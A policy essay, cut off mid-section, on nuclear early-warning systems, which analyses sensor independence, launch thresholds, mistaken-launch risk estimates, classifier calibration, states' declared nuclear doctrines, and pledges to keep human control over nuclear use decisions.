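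Machine learning could undo the benefit of using different types of sensor, because an infrared satellite and a radar can feed models that share training data or code. Developers would probably train both models on simulated attacks, and if the simulations shared a source, both models would learn the same errors about what an attack looks like. A bug in a shared software library or update would also cause errors in both. The number of sensors behind a display such as NORAD's Pathfinder is therefore a poor guide to how much evidence it contains.

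Older systems have shared parts as well. Hayes points out that the strategic and theatre warning systems use the same satellites and ground stations, so bad data or a cyberattack could affect both at once. The 2011 Strategic Command instruction gives a small example of a check that is not independent. In peacetime, operators in the theatre system must take two separate actions to release a missile report, for instance by pressing the release button twice. This prevents accidental releases but not errors of judgment, because an operator who has misjudged the data will take both actions. In a crisis, the site commander may reduce the requirement to one action.

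Measuring independence takes a lot of data. To be 95 per cent confident that the second sensor repeats fewer than 1 in 100 of the first one's false alarms, a tester would need to see about 300 false alarms from the first with no repeats. If the first sensor gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 quiet periods, that takes 3 million periods, or 57 years if each lasts ten minutes. Developers can go faster by feeding both models recorded clutter and simulated faults, though they will test only the faults they think of. A treaty could more easily require separate code and training data than set a limit on the correlation between false alarms.

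### The bar for acting

How high the probability must be depends on what each mistake would cost. Let L_F be the loss from acting on a false alarm and L_M the loss from waiting during a real attack, both compared with what the right choice would have brought. Let p be the probability of an attack. Acting is a mistake only if there is no attack, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × L_F. Waiting is a mistake only if there is one, so its expected loss is p × L_M. Acting is better when p × L_M is greater than (1 − p) × L_F, which rearranges to:

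act only if p > L_F/(L_F + L_M)

If acting on a false alarm would be as bad as waiting during a real attack, the threshold for acting is a 50 per cent probability that the attack is real. If acting on a false alarm would be 99 times as bad, the threshold is 99 per cent.

Each alert step has its own threshold for how likely an attack must be. An unnecessary conference wastes little more than some officers' time. If failing to call one in a real attack would be a thousand times worse, the threshold for calling one is about 0.1 per cent. The alarm in the example, with a 1 per cent chance of being real, easily justifies a conference but comes nowhere near justifying a launch.

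Sending bombers into the air is a harder case. Crews can turn back if the alarm proves false, but Standley and colleagues observe that an enemy who sees the bombers take off may then have to decide whether to launch on warning. L_F therefore has to include what that enemy might do out of fear.

For a nuclear launch, L_F is the loss from a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. L_M is smaller than it seems, because launching does not stop the missiles already on their way, and most of the people under them will die either way. Waiting adds the loss of weapons on the ground and the risk that leaders, or the communications they need to order a reply, will not survive. If L_F is 100 and L_M is 25, the required certainty is 80 per cent. A state whose submarines can retaliate even if its silos are destroyed might have an L_M of only 1, which raises the required certainty to 99 per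 cent.

In a joint statement reported by Common Dreams (2015), American and Russian generals argued that both countries could give up launch on warning without weakening deterrence, because both had forces designed to withstand a first strike and retaliate.

War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* argues, in opposition, that even an unlikely surprise attack is a large risk because it could destroy the fixed forces meant for the counterstrike. In the rule's terms, it claims that L_M is large. The argument is weak for a country with many submarines at sea and much stronger for one whose few missiles are in places the enemy knows.

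The rule itself is also open to objection, because its formula takes the prior as given when a government's choice of bar may change it. Another article in War on the Rocks concedes that a posture of launching under attack raises the risk of a mistaken launch, and notes that it deters only if adversaries believe the weapons would be used. A state that announced a bar of 99.9 per cent might tempt an enemy who thought it could keep the evidence below that level. I think this worry is overstated where retaliation is certain anyway, but elsewhere it is a serious reason to keep the bar vague.

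A rival can also affect L_M. In a RAND paper summarised by Baum (2020), Barrett advises the United States to consider visible changes to its own forces that would make them less of a threat to Russia's ability to retaliate. If Moscow believed in the changes, it would have less to lose by waiting and its threshold for acting would rise, which would make Americans safer from a Russian false alarm. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, argue that a country unsure of its ability to retaliate is more likely to accept risky automation. The states with the lowest thresholds may therefore also have the least reliable alarms.

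Standley and colleagues tried to quantify the rule using records of wars between 1816 and 2007. They concluded that no achievable false-alarm rate could justify launch on warning if the retaliation that might follow was unlimited in scale. Launching could be rational if the sensors showed that the attack was limited, for example to ten missiles. Their figures probably set the threshold too low. They put the chance of an attack on NATO at about 9 per cent a year, based on wars of every size, whereas an officer responding to an alarm needs to know the chance of a nuclear attack in the next few minutes. Still, the result suggests that a warning system should report how large an attack appears to be as well as how probable it is.

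The simple rule also leaves out the option of waiting for more evidence. Blum and Paté-Cornell include it in their model, where an analyst weighs what the next signal might reveal against the lead time that a response needs. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Appendix and Supplement to "Analyzing and Reducing the Risks"*, give rough estimates of how waiting would shorten the time to decide. Facing intercontinental missiles, an American president would most likely have about 20 minutes after a report from one type of sensor, and 15 if officers waited for the second. For a Russian president the figures are 16 and 11. Waiting for the second sensor therefore takes about five minutes, and in the invented example its report raises the probability from 1 to 99 per cent. There may be no time to wait if the missile comes from a nearby submarine.

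Crews may also feel pressure not to wait. The Arms Control Association's *The 1970s ICBM 'Window of Vulnerability' Still Lingers* quotes Blair's claim that in the two most frightening false warnings, crews took eight minutes to cancel the alarm instead of the three the protocol allowed, and were fired immediately.

### Estimates of a mistaken launch

NORAD used to release figures on its false alarms, and several researchers have estimated from them how often a false alarm might lead to war. Each year from 1977 to 1983, NORAD held between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences and either zero or two Threat Assessment Conferences. It is not known to have held a Missile Attack Conference.

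Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, built a mathematical model of the steps from an alarm to a launch. They found that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless they adopted launch on warning, and cited evidence that both superpowers expected to do so in a serious crisis. NORAD's data implied that, under this policy, a lengthy crisis would have about a 50 per cent chance of producing a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack. A leader could still refuse to launch, so this figure is not the probability of war. They did not estimate how often such crises happen.

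In this kind of model, an alarm is dangerous if officers cannot explain it before time runs out. Barrett and colleagues assume that the time needed to explain an alarm follows an exponential distribution, with an average that is most likely 3.5 minutes. On that assumption, a few extra minutes greatly reduce the share of alarms still unexplained, from 42 per cent after three minutes to 6 per cent after ten and 0.3 per cent after twenty.

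Their own study estimates the yearly probability that the United States or Russia launches in response to a false alarm. They call this inadvertent war, although in SIPRI's terms it is accidental. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to such a launch, and treated false alarms as random events with a constant average rate. For most inputs they chose a range instead of a single number. A computer then drew values from these ranges 10,000 times and calculated the probability each time.

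The model's inputs included the NORAD counts, a yearly chance of a US-Russian crisis of up to 6 per cent, and crises lasting 13 to 30 days. The model requires two types of sensor for a serious alarm in calm periods, but one unexplained report can be enough in a crisis. It was run twice, once assuming that leaders might believe a false alarm at any time and once assuming that they would do so only in a crisis.

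| Yearly probability of a launch on a false alarm | Possible at any time | Possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 per cent range | 0.02–7% | 0.001–5% |
| Median if both sides credibly keep submarines far from each other's coasts | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if both sides lower their alert level half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The top of the range in the first column is 350 times the bottom. One of the most influential inputs, the chance that a leader who considers an immediate launch because of a false alarm would go ahead, is close to a guess. Only one such case is known, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. Barrett and colleagues therefore used a distribution that averages one in three for calm periods. They had no cases from a crisis, so for crises they treated every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. If leaders are much more cautious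 than these distributions assume, the estimates are too high.

The historical record cannot settle how likely such a war is. The 37 years without one up to 2012 are evidence against a yearly probability above 8 per cent, but are compatible with any lower figure. The alarm data are more than 40 years old, and NORAD stopped releasing them in the mid-1980s. The model also assumes that the Russian system works much like the American one. Podvig (2025) adds that hardly any documents about nuclear accidents are available and that most of what is known comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. He is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents have become public.

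The comparisons between policies are more useful than the totals. Moving submarines back reduces risk in the model because it gives officers longer to explain an alarm, and that would hold under many other assumptions. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Hellman likewise values such analysis partly because it can reveal paths to nuclear use that people would otherwise miss. The effect of better filtering is less clear. When Barrett and colleagues reduced the false-alarm rate in the model, the estimated risk fell by a smaller proportion. This is partly a result of their statistical method, since fewer past alarms provide less evidence that officers reliably dismiss them. A military that rarely saw a false alarm might have the same problem in practice.

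### Why a model's score may not be a probability

All these calculations need probabilities, and a classifier's score is easy to mistake for one because it often lies between 0 and 1. Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that nine in ten tracks with a score of 0.9 turn out to be missiles. Raw scores often aren't calibrated. *Evidence of Absence* used separate recordings to convert scores into frequencies, which reduced the average gap between the score and the observed frequency of hazards from 0.167 to 0.034.

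Militaries lack the data to convert a warning system's score into a probability of nuclear attack. *Advance warning of γ-ray blazar flares from Fermi-LAT light curves* (2026), which tests software for predicting outbursts from distant galaxies, makes this kind of conversion with a common method, fitting a simple curve to examples of both outcomes. If the calibration data contain only one outcome, the software stays uncalibrated. Militaries have recorded thousands of test and space launches, so they can calibrate the statement "this is a missile", but they have no examples for calibrating "this is a nuclear attack".

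A classifier's score also depends on the mix of examples in its training data. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of simulated attacks and quiet periods, and it is perfectly calibrated on that mix. A score of 0.99 then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 99. If the real prior probability of an attack is 1 in 1,000,000, that score raises it to only about 1 in 10,000. An officer who read the score as a 99 per cent chance of attack would overestimate the probability by a factor of nearly 10,000, even though the software was working as intended.

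Calibration can also fail when conditions change. The galaxy study handles gradual change by reserving the most recent fifth of its training data for calibration, which keeps the scores in line with the latest behaviour. This would help a warning system as the seasons changed or a sensor aged, but it would do little in the first minutes of a war, when there might be jamming, damaged sensors and missiles that nobody had seen in flight. *Evidence of Absence* reports a good result, but it doesn't show that calibration would hold under such conditions, because its test recordings came from the same collection as those used for calibration. Frequent recalibration also complicates arms control, because a fixed cut-off of 0.99 can mean something different after every update.

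Deception is worse than ordinary change because an opponent can look for inputs that a model gets wrong. Horowitz and colleagues describe how false data can make a deep-learning system misidentify an object with high confidence, and how tampering with its training data can teach it the wrong thing. Blair warned that hackers could corrupt the warning data a president would rely on. A false-alarm rate measured over quiet years does not account for an attacker who chooses when to cause a false alarm.

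### Why the same score is not the same threshold

Two rival states could use identical sensors and software, treat the same score as a warning of attack, and still respond differently. If the first has submarines that could retaliate after any strike, and a mistaken launch would be 99 times as bad for it as waiting through a real attack, its threshold for launching is 99 per cent. If the second has a few missiles in known silos and puts the ratio at 4, its threshold is 80 per cent. In the invented example, a single peacetime alarm means a 1 per cent chance of attack, so both wait. In the crisis, the same alarm means a 91 per cent chance, so under the rule the second state launches and the first does not.

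Real states would also differ in their sensors, training data and calibration, so the same score would stand for different evidence. Agreeing on a probability instead would remove that difficulty, but each government would have to accept a prior that depends on how likely it thinks the other is to attack. Comparing equipment would be easier, since the states could, for instance, run both systems on the same recorded launches and false tracks and exchange the hit rates, the false-alarm rates and the number of errors that two sensors made together. Even with identical results, the state with vulnerable missiles would have reason to act on weaker evidence until it could protect them.

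## What nuclear-armed states say would make them use nuclear weapons

Most of the nine nuclear-armed states have published a threshold for using nuclear weapons. These thresholds mainly concern what an enemy does, with little or nothing on how the government would establish that the enemy had done it. None of the nine has announced how sure it must be of an attack before it would launch.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review Fact Sheet* (2022) sets out the American position, and the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) sets out the Russian one. China restated its policy in two white papers in 2025, which are examined in Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026). The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' brochure *La dissuasion nucléaire française* treats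 the president's latest speech as the only authority on French doctrine. That speech is currently *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion* (2026), delivered at the Île Longue submarine base on 2 March. India issued a short statement in January 2003, North Korea passed a law in September 2022, and Britain restates its policy in defence reviews. Pakistan has not published a full doctrine, so its row in the table relies on an interview with the general who ran its arsenal.

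| State | Declared condition for nuclear use | Can a warning alone meet it? | Who decides on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | "Extreme circumstances", to defend the vital interests of the country, its allies or partners | The text doesn't exclude it | President |
| Russia | An attack with weapons of mass destruction, a conventional attack that creates a "critical threat", or reliable data on a missile launch or mass air attack, among others | Yes, expressly | President |
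| China | Never first, in any circumstances | Unclear, because a launch before impact may or may not count as first use | Central Military Commission |
| France | A threat to vital interests, which France does not define | The text doesn't exclude it | President |
| United Kingdom | Extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of NATO allies | The text doesn't exclude it | Prime minister |
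| India | A nuclear attack on Indian territory or forces; possibly a major biological or chemical attack | Apparently not | Civilian leaders, through the Nuclear Command Authority |
| Pakistan | Heavy loss of territory or forces, economic strangulation, or internal destabilisation | The interview doesn't cover it | National Command Authority |
| North Korea | An attack on the state, its leaders or key sites that has begun or that it judges to be near, among others | Yes, even before a launch | Kim Jong Un |
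| Israel | None; it does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons | No text | Not public |

None of these statements gives a confidence level, a required number of sensors or an acceptable false-alarm rate. Only the Russian text mentions reliability. American officers grade warnings as no, medium or high confidence, but this scale isn't part of declared policy, and the public doesn't know what probability "high" represents.

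The last column shows who may order nuclear use, but no declared policy specifies who decides whether a warning is sound. Warning officers, and increasingly software, shape the conclusion that an American president receives.

### Where a warning is enough

Russia's text comes closest to a published rule about early warning. It lists five conditions that "enable the possibility" of nuclear use, and the first is "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking Russia or its allies. The condition can be met before any missile lands, and the data don't have to show that the missiles carry nuclear warheads. This is understandable, since satellites and radars can't reliably tell nuclear from conventional warheads, but it means that a conventional missile could meet the condition.

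The fifth condition covers a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons. It is stricter because it requires the weapons to have crossed the Russian border, in addition to reliable data about the launch. Only Russia knows what data it counts as reliable, although both sides can locate the border on a map.

"Reliable" might mean that two types of sensor agree, that the command post has accepted the warning as valid, or just that the president believes it. English translations also differ on the noun it modifies. The ministry's translation uses "data", which suggests sensor readings. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute's translation, *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), uses "information", which is closer to the Russian word and could include a report from a spy.

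The two translations differ more seriously on the third condition, which concerns sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. The ministry's version covers "actions by an adversary affecting" these sites, whereas the institute's covers "a strike" on them. Hacking a warning computer clearly affects it but arguably isn't a strike. The Russian noun, *vozdeystviye*, is closer to the ministry's version. Negotiators would need to settle such words in every official language of an agreement, because each government will apply the version its own officers use.

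On 19 November 2024, the date of the decree approving the text, Ukraine fired American-made ballistic missiles at Russia's Bryansk region. On a literal reading, that satisfied the first condition on Russia's list. Ukraine has since sent large waves of drones across the border, which might satisfy the fifth. Russia did not use nuclear weapons. The list therefore shows when Russia allows itself to consider nuclear use, but the threshold for actual use is evidently higher, and outsiders have to guess by how much.

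North Korea's law goes further, because several of its conditions for nuclear use apply if an attack has begun or if North Korea judges that one is near. The law can therefore justify nuclear use before anyone has launched anything. North Korea has no known missile-warning satellites, and a judgement that an attack is near would depend heavily on intelligence about troop movements and intentions.

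North Korea's nuclear law gives Kim Jong Un all decisive powers over nuclear weapons. But if an attack endangers the command system, the law requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan made in advance. It does not specify whether machines or officers would carry out the strike, or how anyone would establish that the system was in danger. A mistaken finding of danger could start a nuclear war without a new decision by Kim.

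### Whether no first use allows launch on warning

Both 2025 white papers repeat that China will never use nuclear weapons first, and that it will "unconditionally" not use them against states without nuclear weapons. This pledge seems to rule out launching on a false warning. But the November paper also lists "rapid response" and early warning among the capabilities China is building. A state that always waits for the first warheads to land needs weapons that survive more than it needs speed. The Pentagon believes that China is developing an "early warning counterstrike" capability, which is much the same as launch on warning.

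The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's Academy of Military Science, held that China could launch after confirming that nuclear missiles were on their way but before they exploded, without breaking its no-first-use pledge. Whether a launch would keep the pledge then depends on what counts as "confirmed", a term as open to interpretation as Russia's "reliable".

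Saalman also cites a study of Chinese command arrangements written for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body. According to the study, a nuclear order would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, bypassing the joint headquarters that runs conventional campaigns. This would save time but leave fewer people able to question a warning.

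India's wording is tighter. In a 2003 statement, it promised to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation for a nuclear attack "on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere", which most readers would take to mean an attack that has already arrived. But the policy may not last. In 2019 Rajnath Singh, the defence minister, said India had strictly followed no first use but that what happened in future would depend on the circumstances.

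### Formulas that could cover almost anything

Declared American policy leaves open whether a missile warning counts as "extreme circumstances." The Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* describes one firm limit, a promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT that keep their non-proliferation obligations. That promise does not apply to a warning of attack from Russia or China, since both have nuclear weapons.

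A state can also change its plans for nuclear use without changing its declaratory policy. In August 2026, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, previewed a review of US nuclear strategy. The Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026) reports that they confirmed declaratory policy would not change, but that the review will recommend more options for limited nuclear use. They gave little indication of whether the United States would use the additional weapons first or only in retaliation.

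According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), Colby wants a strategy that matches American interests that are "non-existential" in specific cases. That is hard to reconcile with the official formula, "extreme circumstances", unless the phrase is read very broadly. A rival that followed only the formula would see no change in the American threshold, even if planners were lowering it.

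Macron said openly that France had deliberately never stated its vital interests precisely, and that its red lines were not legible and could not be. The ministry's brochure describes France as legible about its doctrine. Both can be true if France is open about its principles, its forces and who orders the use of nuclear weapons, but keeps secret what would lead the president to give that order.

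France also keeps the option of a nuclear "warning", a single nuclear strike that it would never repeat, to show an enemy that the conflict has changed in nature. French calls this *avertissement* and early warning *alerte avancée*, but English uses "warning" for both, so the drafter of an English text would have to distinguish the strike from warnings based on sensors.

Macron listed early warning among the capabilities that help a state manage a missile attack before it crosses the nuclear threshold. According to the brochure, the president relies on an "autonomous" assessment of the threat and can change the alert level of French nuclear forces openly or discreetly. But Macron also said Europe needs new collective means of early warning, so this autonomy is probably incomplete. An agreement could not easily cover a change in alert level that a president can make in secret.

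France and Britain have less reason than others to act on a warning, because each keeps at least one missile submarine at sea, where it would probably survive a first strike. For decades, Britain has kept its patrolling submarine at several days' notice to fire. Its government still says it will remain "deliberately ambiguous" about when, how and at what scale it would use nuclear weapons.

Khalid Kidwai, who ran the organisation that manages Pakistan's arsenal, told two Italian physicists that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered a large part of its territory, destroyed a large part of its army or air force, strangled its economy, or destabilised it from within. He didn't say how large these losses of territory or forces would have to be. Perry World House recounts that India carried out airstrikes deep inside Pakistan in May 2025. During the fighting, Pakistan's armed forces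 announced that the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons. The defence minister then denied there was any such meeting. Indian officials had to work out whether Pakistan had raised its nuclear alert level, made a threat or muddled its announcements.

Israel's standing position is that it will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. It concerns possession, not the conditions for use. If Israel signed a promise about how it would treat warnings before a nuclear launch, it would effectively admit that it has nuclear weapons.

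### Why governments keep the line vague

Governments treat this vagueness as useful. France's ambiguity about its vital interests is deliberate, according to a record of the Assemblée nationale's defence committee. Russia's principles include "uncertainty for a potential adversary" about the scale, time and place of nuclear use. In its 2022 review, as quoted by Foreign Policy, the United States aims to "complicate an adversary's entire decision calculus".

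One reason for leaving the threshold vague is that a stated line may invite action just below it. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who did much to shape deterrence theory, described "salami tactics" in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in which an opponent takes a step too small to justify a serious response, waits, and takes another. A government that announced it would use nuclear weapons if an invader reached its capital would be telling the invader that it could safely take the suburbs.

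The usual historical example is Dean Acheson's speech of January 1950, in which the US secretary of state described an American defence perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded in June. Historians disagree about how much the speech mattered to Stalin, who had approved the invasion, so the example is weaker evidence than its fame suggests.

The same objection applies to announcing a standard of evidence. If a state said it would launch only after satellites and radars had both detected at least ten missiles, an enemy could jam the radars or fire only nine. Either tactic would gain the enemy little against a state whose submarines could retaliate anyway.

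A second worry is that a government will be bound by a line it has stated. In 2012 President Barack Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. A year later a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and he had to choose between a war he didn't want and the appearance of backing down. He settled for a deal to remove Syria's declared chemical weapons. The stakes would be much higher with a nuclear promise. Macron argued against a rigid guarantee to France's allies because it would lower the nuclear threshold and reduce adversaries' uncertainty. If France had promised a nuclear response to a particular attack on Poland, for instance, its president might feel obliged to order one when he would otherwise have waited.

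Outsiders may welcome a state's published conditions for nuclear use when they restrain its threats. *The limits of nuclear threats* (Podvig, 2026) describes how Putin threatened countries that might interfere with his invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and three days later raised the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces. The UN General Assembly voted overwhelmingly to deplore the increase in readiness. Russian officials then denied any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine and began referring to Russia's published conditions for using them.

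Russia's 2020 doctrine allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack that threatened "the very existence of the state". The Arms Control Association's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine* reports that by November 2024 the threshold was a "critical threat" to sovereignty and territorial integrity, which sounds like a lower bar. The doctrine allows Russia to adjust it as circumstances change, so a limit lasts only as long as Russia keeps it in the text. If the limit were part of an agreement with other states, a government would at least have to break or leave that agreement before changing it.

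A precise standard of evidence could also expose a state's weaknesses. Under the rule in the previous section, the bar for acting depends only on how L_F, the loss from acting on a false alarm, compares with L_M, the loss from waiting during a real attack. A rival that knew the bar, b, could work backwards:

L_F ÷ L_M = b ÷ (1 − b)

A bar of 80 per cent, for instance, implies a ratio of only 4, which suggests that the state expects a first strike to badly damage its ability to retaliate. No government wants to publish that, so a vulnerable state would have reason to announce a higher bar than it meant to apply, and its rivals would have reason to doubt the announcement.

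The Jakarta Post (2022) reports that the Obama administration considered a no-first-use policy but dropped it after objections from allies including Japan. Countries that rely on American protection want their enemies to fear a nuclear response to a conventional or chemical attack too. The 2022 review considered both no first use and "sole purpose", a declaration that nuclear weapons exist only to deter or answer a nuclear attack. It rejected both, citing an "unacceptable level of risk".

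### The case against vagueness

Keeping a threshold hidden makes inadvertent escalation more likely. The Arms Control Association's *New Nuclear Posture Review Sends Mixed Signals* points to American plans that combine cyber operations with bombers and missiles, some of which can carry either conventional or nuclear weapons. An adversary might mistake their use for a nuclear attack, and this danger is greater while the United States refuses to rule out striking first. Russia's first condition for nuclear use, reliable data on a ballistic missile launch, adds to the danger. An American commander might regard a conventional missile strike as well below the nuclear threshold while Russian officers were reporting that the condition had been met.

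Clearer wording would not remove every misunderstanding. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, argues that Russia and the West mean different things by deterrence. In Russian military thought, "strategic deterrence" is a continuous effort to influence an adversary in peace and war through military and non-military measures. Russia might put forces on alert to send a message, and a Western analyst, or a model trained on Western assumptions, might mistake this for preparation to fire. The model would then be wrong even though it was working as designed. Zatsepina's argument is conceptual and makes no claim about what AI Russia's nuclear forces use, but it identifies an error that no test of sensors would reveal. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, sees a similar problem between China and the United States, and thinks widening gaps in perception increasingly shape their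 nuclear relationship.

Defenders of ambiguous thresholds can point out that India has bombed Pakistan, Iran has fired missiles at Israel, and Ukraine has struck Russia for years, all without nuclear use. This is somewhat reassuring, but a few conflicts can't show that ambiguous thresholds are safe. If they led to nuclear war in one such conflict out of 50, the chance of getting through five conflicts without nuclear war would still be about 90 per cent.

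Most of this dispute is about which provocations, such as an invasion, bombardment or blockade, would bring a nuclear response. A state has less reason to be vague about how carefully it checks that an attack is real. Not ruling out launch on warning helps deter a first strike, because the enemy must then fear that the silos will be empty when its warheads arrive. A state gains much less by leaving the enemy unsure whether one faulty sensor could set off a launch.

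Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) suggests a possible objection. It describes "the threat that leaves something to chance", in which a confrontation could get out of hand, so both sides have a reason to back away. On this view, even a state's carelessness might deter. But the threat works only if backing away reduces the danger. The argument therefore has some force in a crisis, when false alarms are more dangerous and a rival can reduce the tension. It doesn't apply to a computer chip that fails outside a crisis, like the one that caused the American false alarms of June 1980, because no change in Soviet behaviour would have prevented the failure.

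Negotiators could let each government keep secret which acts it would answer with nuclear weapons, and still ask all of them to accept a minimum standard of evidence. A shared standard would also reveal less than one a government set for itself. If every signatory promised to confirm an attack with two types of sensor, the promise would not reveal which of them had vulnerable missiles.

### Which lines hold under pressure

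A standard of evidence is useful only if leaders keep to it in a crisis, when rivals may barely be speaking. Schelling studied how people coordinate in such conditions by asking them where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not arrange it. A majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. The station's only advantage over many other places was that each person could expect the other to think of it. Such answers are now called focal points.

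Schelling thought that enemies find limits in war in much the same way. In the Korean War, the United States generally kept its bombing south of the Yalu River, the border with China, and did not use nuclear weapons. In the Second World War, Germany and the Western Allies never used poison gas against each other on the battlefield, although both had plenty. Each side could arrive at a rule of "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. The limits that held were simple and discrete, since a bomber had either crossed the river or not, and both sides would have seen a breach.

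The line between conventional and nuclear weapons has these properties too. A small nuclear weapon might do less damage than a heavy conventional raid, but everyone would know that someone had used one. Macron relies on this line when he rejects battlefield nuclear weapons and insists on a total break between conventional and nuclear war. Colby hopes that limited options would "stand the chance of favorably managing escalation". By Schelling's reasoning, this would be difficult, because after a few nuclear explosions there is no equally obvious place for both sides to stop.

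A probability makes a poor threshold by these standards. Suppose states agreed never to launch unless they were at least 95 per cent sure of an attack. The rule is short, but there is no meaningful difference between 95 per cent and 94, and a president who was 94 per cent sure with a few minutes left would be tempted to round up. Round numbers can work as speed limits because drivers and police can both measure speed. Nobody can measure the probability of a nuclear attack in the same way. A classifier's score is no substitute, because rivals could not see it and the government itself could not be sure it was right.

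Rules about what software may do vary more in clarity. "No machine learning in early warning" is as clear as "no gas", but if SciTec's description of its American warning software is correct, machine learning is already in use there. "Machine learning may filter tracks but may not assess attacks" is closer to "some gas", because deleting a track amounts to assessing it as harmless.

"No software may recommend nuclear use" would draw a clearer line. No state has announced a system that does this, so none would have to admit to giving one up. The rule would also have to cover rankings, because a developer could otherwise have the software rank the options without calling the first one a recommendation. Checking compliance would be harder, because other states cannot see the software. Two command posts with identical screens can run different programs, and an update can change either program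 overnight.

A rule that a human must decide is simpler, which probably helps explain why several governments have been willing to pledge it. The rule is less clear-cut than it appears, even though either a person ordered the launch or nobody did. North Korea's provision for an automatic strike seems to break it. But if a president had seven minutes, a single confidence score and a habit of trusting it, the decision would legally be the president's, though the software might have determined most of it. A rival also could not see a breach, because a missile launched on a president's order looks the same from a satellite as one launched by a machine.

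A rule of no nuclear launch until a nuclear weapon has exploded fits Schelling's description much better. The rule can be stated in one sentence, an explosion either happens or does not, and many countries' satellites and seismic stations would detect it. India's pledge comes close to this rule, as did China's while China planned to absorb an attack before retaliating.

The rule would prevent a launch based on a false report of incoming missiles. But it would also prohibit launch on warning, contradict Russia's first condition and require states with vulnerable missiles to risk losing them, so several governments would probably refuse it. Setting the threshold earlier, at a confirmed track or a sensor reading, would let them launch in time, but only one side can observe those events. Rivals would need inspections or shared data to know whether anyone was respecting the threshold.

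## Agreeing that humans keep control of the decision

Governments have made more progress on promising that humans will decide on nuclear use than on any other form of agreement. The United States, Britain, France and China have each endorsed a version of this promise. All the versions contain the words "human control", but some cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while others also cover the information that leads to it, including early warning.

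### Informing, deciding and executing

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint working paper to the United Nations on responsible practices for nuclear-armed states. In a passage Shanahan quotes, they promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The Pentagon made almost the same promise about the president's decisions in its Nuclear Posture Review that year.

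In a much shorter statement agreed on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026).

The important word for early warning is "informing". A president with minutes to decide has little information except the warning, so assessing the warning is surely critical to informing the decision. Under the US-China statement, which has no equivalent wording, software could detect the missiles, classify them as an attack and recommend a response, and both governments could still say that a human had decided.

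| Step in a missile warning | 2022 US, British and French wording | 2024 US-China wording |
|---|---|---|
| Software discards a track that it scores as harmless | Covered if the step is "critical" | Not covered |
| A warning team reports how confident it is | Covered | Probably not covered |
| Officers or software recommend a response | Covered | Probably not covered |
| The leader orders a launch | Covered | Covered |
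| Crews or machines carry out the order | Covered | Unclear |

The 2022 paper does not mention AI. This helps a drafter because the promise applies to any automation, so nobody has to agree on what counts as AI. The promise's weak point is the word "critical", because each government can decide which actions are critical. For example, Northrop Grumman's filter is meant to remove most false tracks before an operator sees them. A government could call that routine data cleaning, even though removing a real missile's track would be a critical mistake.

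Neither text specifies when the human has to decide. A leader could switch on a system that will launch if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the capital, then claim that this decision, perhaps made months before any launch, was human control. North Korea could defend its plan for an automatic strike in the same way. A drafter could close this gap by requiring a human to decide how to respond to each particular attack after the warning arrives.

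The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, shows how much the choice of wording matters. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once someone had turned Perimeter on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership. If there was none, it treated the leaders as dead and transferred launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker.

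That official still had to decide, so Perimeter would have complied with the US-China wording. It would probably have violated the 2022 wording, because a machine alone determined that the country was under attack and its leaders were dead, and the official had little other information.

Governments have moved away from the broader wording since 2022. Shanahan recounts that the first draft of the US State Department's political declaration on military AI recommended it to all governments as a best practice, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi then agreed only to the narrower promise. They may have left out a commitment on informing the decision because it would have covered the warning software that both countries are developing, but this is a guess.

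### Resolution 80/23

Mexico tried to extend the promise from the decision to the systems around it. It led consultations from July 2025 and introduced a draft in the First Committee, the part of the UN General Assembly that deals with disarmament. The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 as resolution 80/23. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) contains four operative paragraphs, the part of a resolution that calls for action:

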